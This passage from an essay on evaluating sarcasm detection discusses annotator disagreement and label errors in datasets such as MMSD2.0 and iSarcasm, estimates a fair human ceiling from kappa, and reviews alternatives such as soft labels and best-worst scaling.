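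Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong. Qin and colleagues' annotators were postgraduate students at Chinese universities judging English tweets, and they could have shared a misreading. Oprea and Magdy describe a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled. The Indian linguists disagreed with the Americans more than people of the same nationality disagreed with each other.

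Annotators may also agree because they use a loose definition or have seen the same hint. The podcast annotators labelled "Usually we're separated by oceans and stars" as sarcastic partly because of its playful tone, though the speaker was enjoying a first meeting in person and mocked nobody. They had also read the language models' explanations before judging. Haman cites experimental evidence that model suggestions shift people's labels on subjective tasks and can make models look better when they are tested against those labels.

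### What ambiguity cannot explain

People do far better than models on some curated tests, such as PunchBench, so most people must have found those items clear. But PunchBench left out pairs its voters disagreed on, just as ContentBench left out posts that three strong models disagreed on.

The iSarcasm tweets avoid this problem because nobody selected them for agreement. The majority vote of human readers had an F1 of 0.616 on the sarcastic class, while seven detectors from that period scored between 0.286 and 0.364. Always answering "sarcastic" would score 0.319. Ambiguity may account for the gap between 0.616 and 1, but it does not explain why the detectors did about as well as a constant answer on tweets that people could often interpret correctly. Those detectors are much weaker than today's models, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-5.4.

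GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 45% of the 1,372 non-sarcastic posts in MMSD2.0, or roughly 620 posts. Some of these may be sarcastic posts that the annotators missed. The annotators found 78 sarcastic posts among those the original test set labelled sincere. As a rough estimate, if they missed 30% of such posts, as the outsiders did in iSarcasm, about 33 remain mislabelled. Even if they missed half, the number would be 78, about an eighth of GPT-5.4's false alarms. Most of those false alarms are therefore posts that human readers would also call sincere.

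### Estimating a fair ceiling

A perfect score is the wrong target when the labels contain mistakes, but agreement between annotators gives an estimate of the right one. Suppose that half of the posts are sarcastic, and that each annotator independently labels a post correctly with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability A = a² + (1 − a)², and kappa is

κ = 2A − 1 = (2a − 1)², so a = (1 + √κ) / 2.

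A model that always knew the right answer would score a against one annotator's labels, and an ordinary reader would score A.

| Kappa | Ordinary reader | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.52 | 76% | 86% |
| 0.37 | 69% | 80% |

If the kappa of 0.81 holds for the whole of MMSD2.0, GPT-5.4's 72.9% is about 18 points below an ordinary reader's score. If the true kappa is closer to the 0.52 that Mukhametsharip and colleagues measured on posts from the same dataset, the gap is only about three points. The hashtag labels make the lower kappa hard to rule out. The formula also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so shared misreadings would make the ceiling look higher than it is.

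Measuring human performance directly is safer. *Sarc7* (2025), which sorts sarcasm into seven types, compared a fifth trained annotator with the consensus of the other four and got an F1 of about 0.67, which it offers as a realistic upper bound for models. Leaving the tested person out of the consensus is important because their own vote would raise their score. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a collection of sarcasm in the Yoruba language, three annotators were unanimous on 83.9% of items. The average annotator therefore matched the majority, which includes their own vote, on 94.6% of items, while two annotators chosen at random agreed on only 89.3%.

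*Yor-Sarc* also keeps the split between annotators, so an item that two of three call sarcastic is labeled 0.667. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of annotators who disagreed about sexism in Arabic texts, describes competitions that score models against such splits, for example with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities. Here, a model that gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.6 is off by 0.067 on each label, for a distance of about 0.13. A model that gives it 0.95 has a distance of about 0.57, even though both models choose the majority label. This method would reward a model for being unsure where people are divided, which a forced yes or no cannot do. But three annotators give only a rough estimate of how divided people are, and the split may come from one inattentive annotator.

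Another option is to ask people to compare posts. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), which draws on its authors' difficulties in labelling MUStARD, suggests best-worst scaling, in which annotators pick the most and least sarcastic items from a small group. Their choices produce a ranking, so they don't have to decide where sarcasm begins. A ranking would also suit models whose main problem is a badly placed cut-off.

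A fair test of captioned images would give several people exactly what the model receives, then score the model and each person against the other people. It would report results separately for posts on which people agreed unanimously and posts on which they disagreed. It would also ask the people who wrote the posts what they meant. iSarcasm cannot provide those answers for a post like the flooded picnic, because Oprea and Magdy's survey excluded tweets whose pictures mattered for judging the sarcasm.
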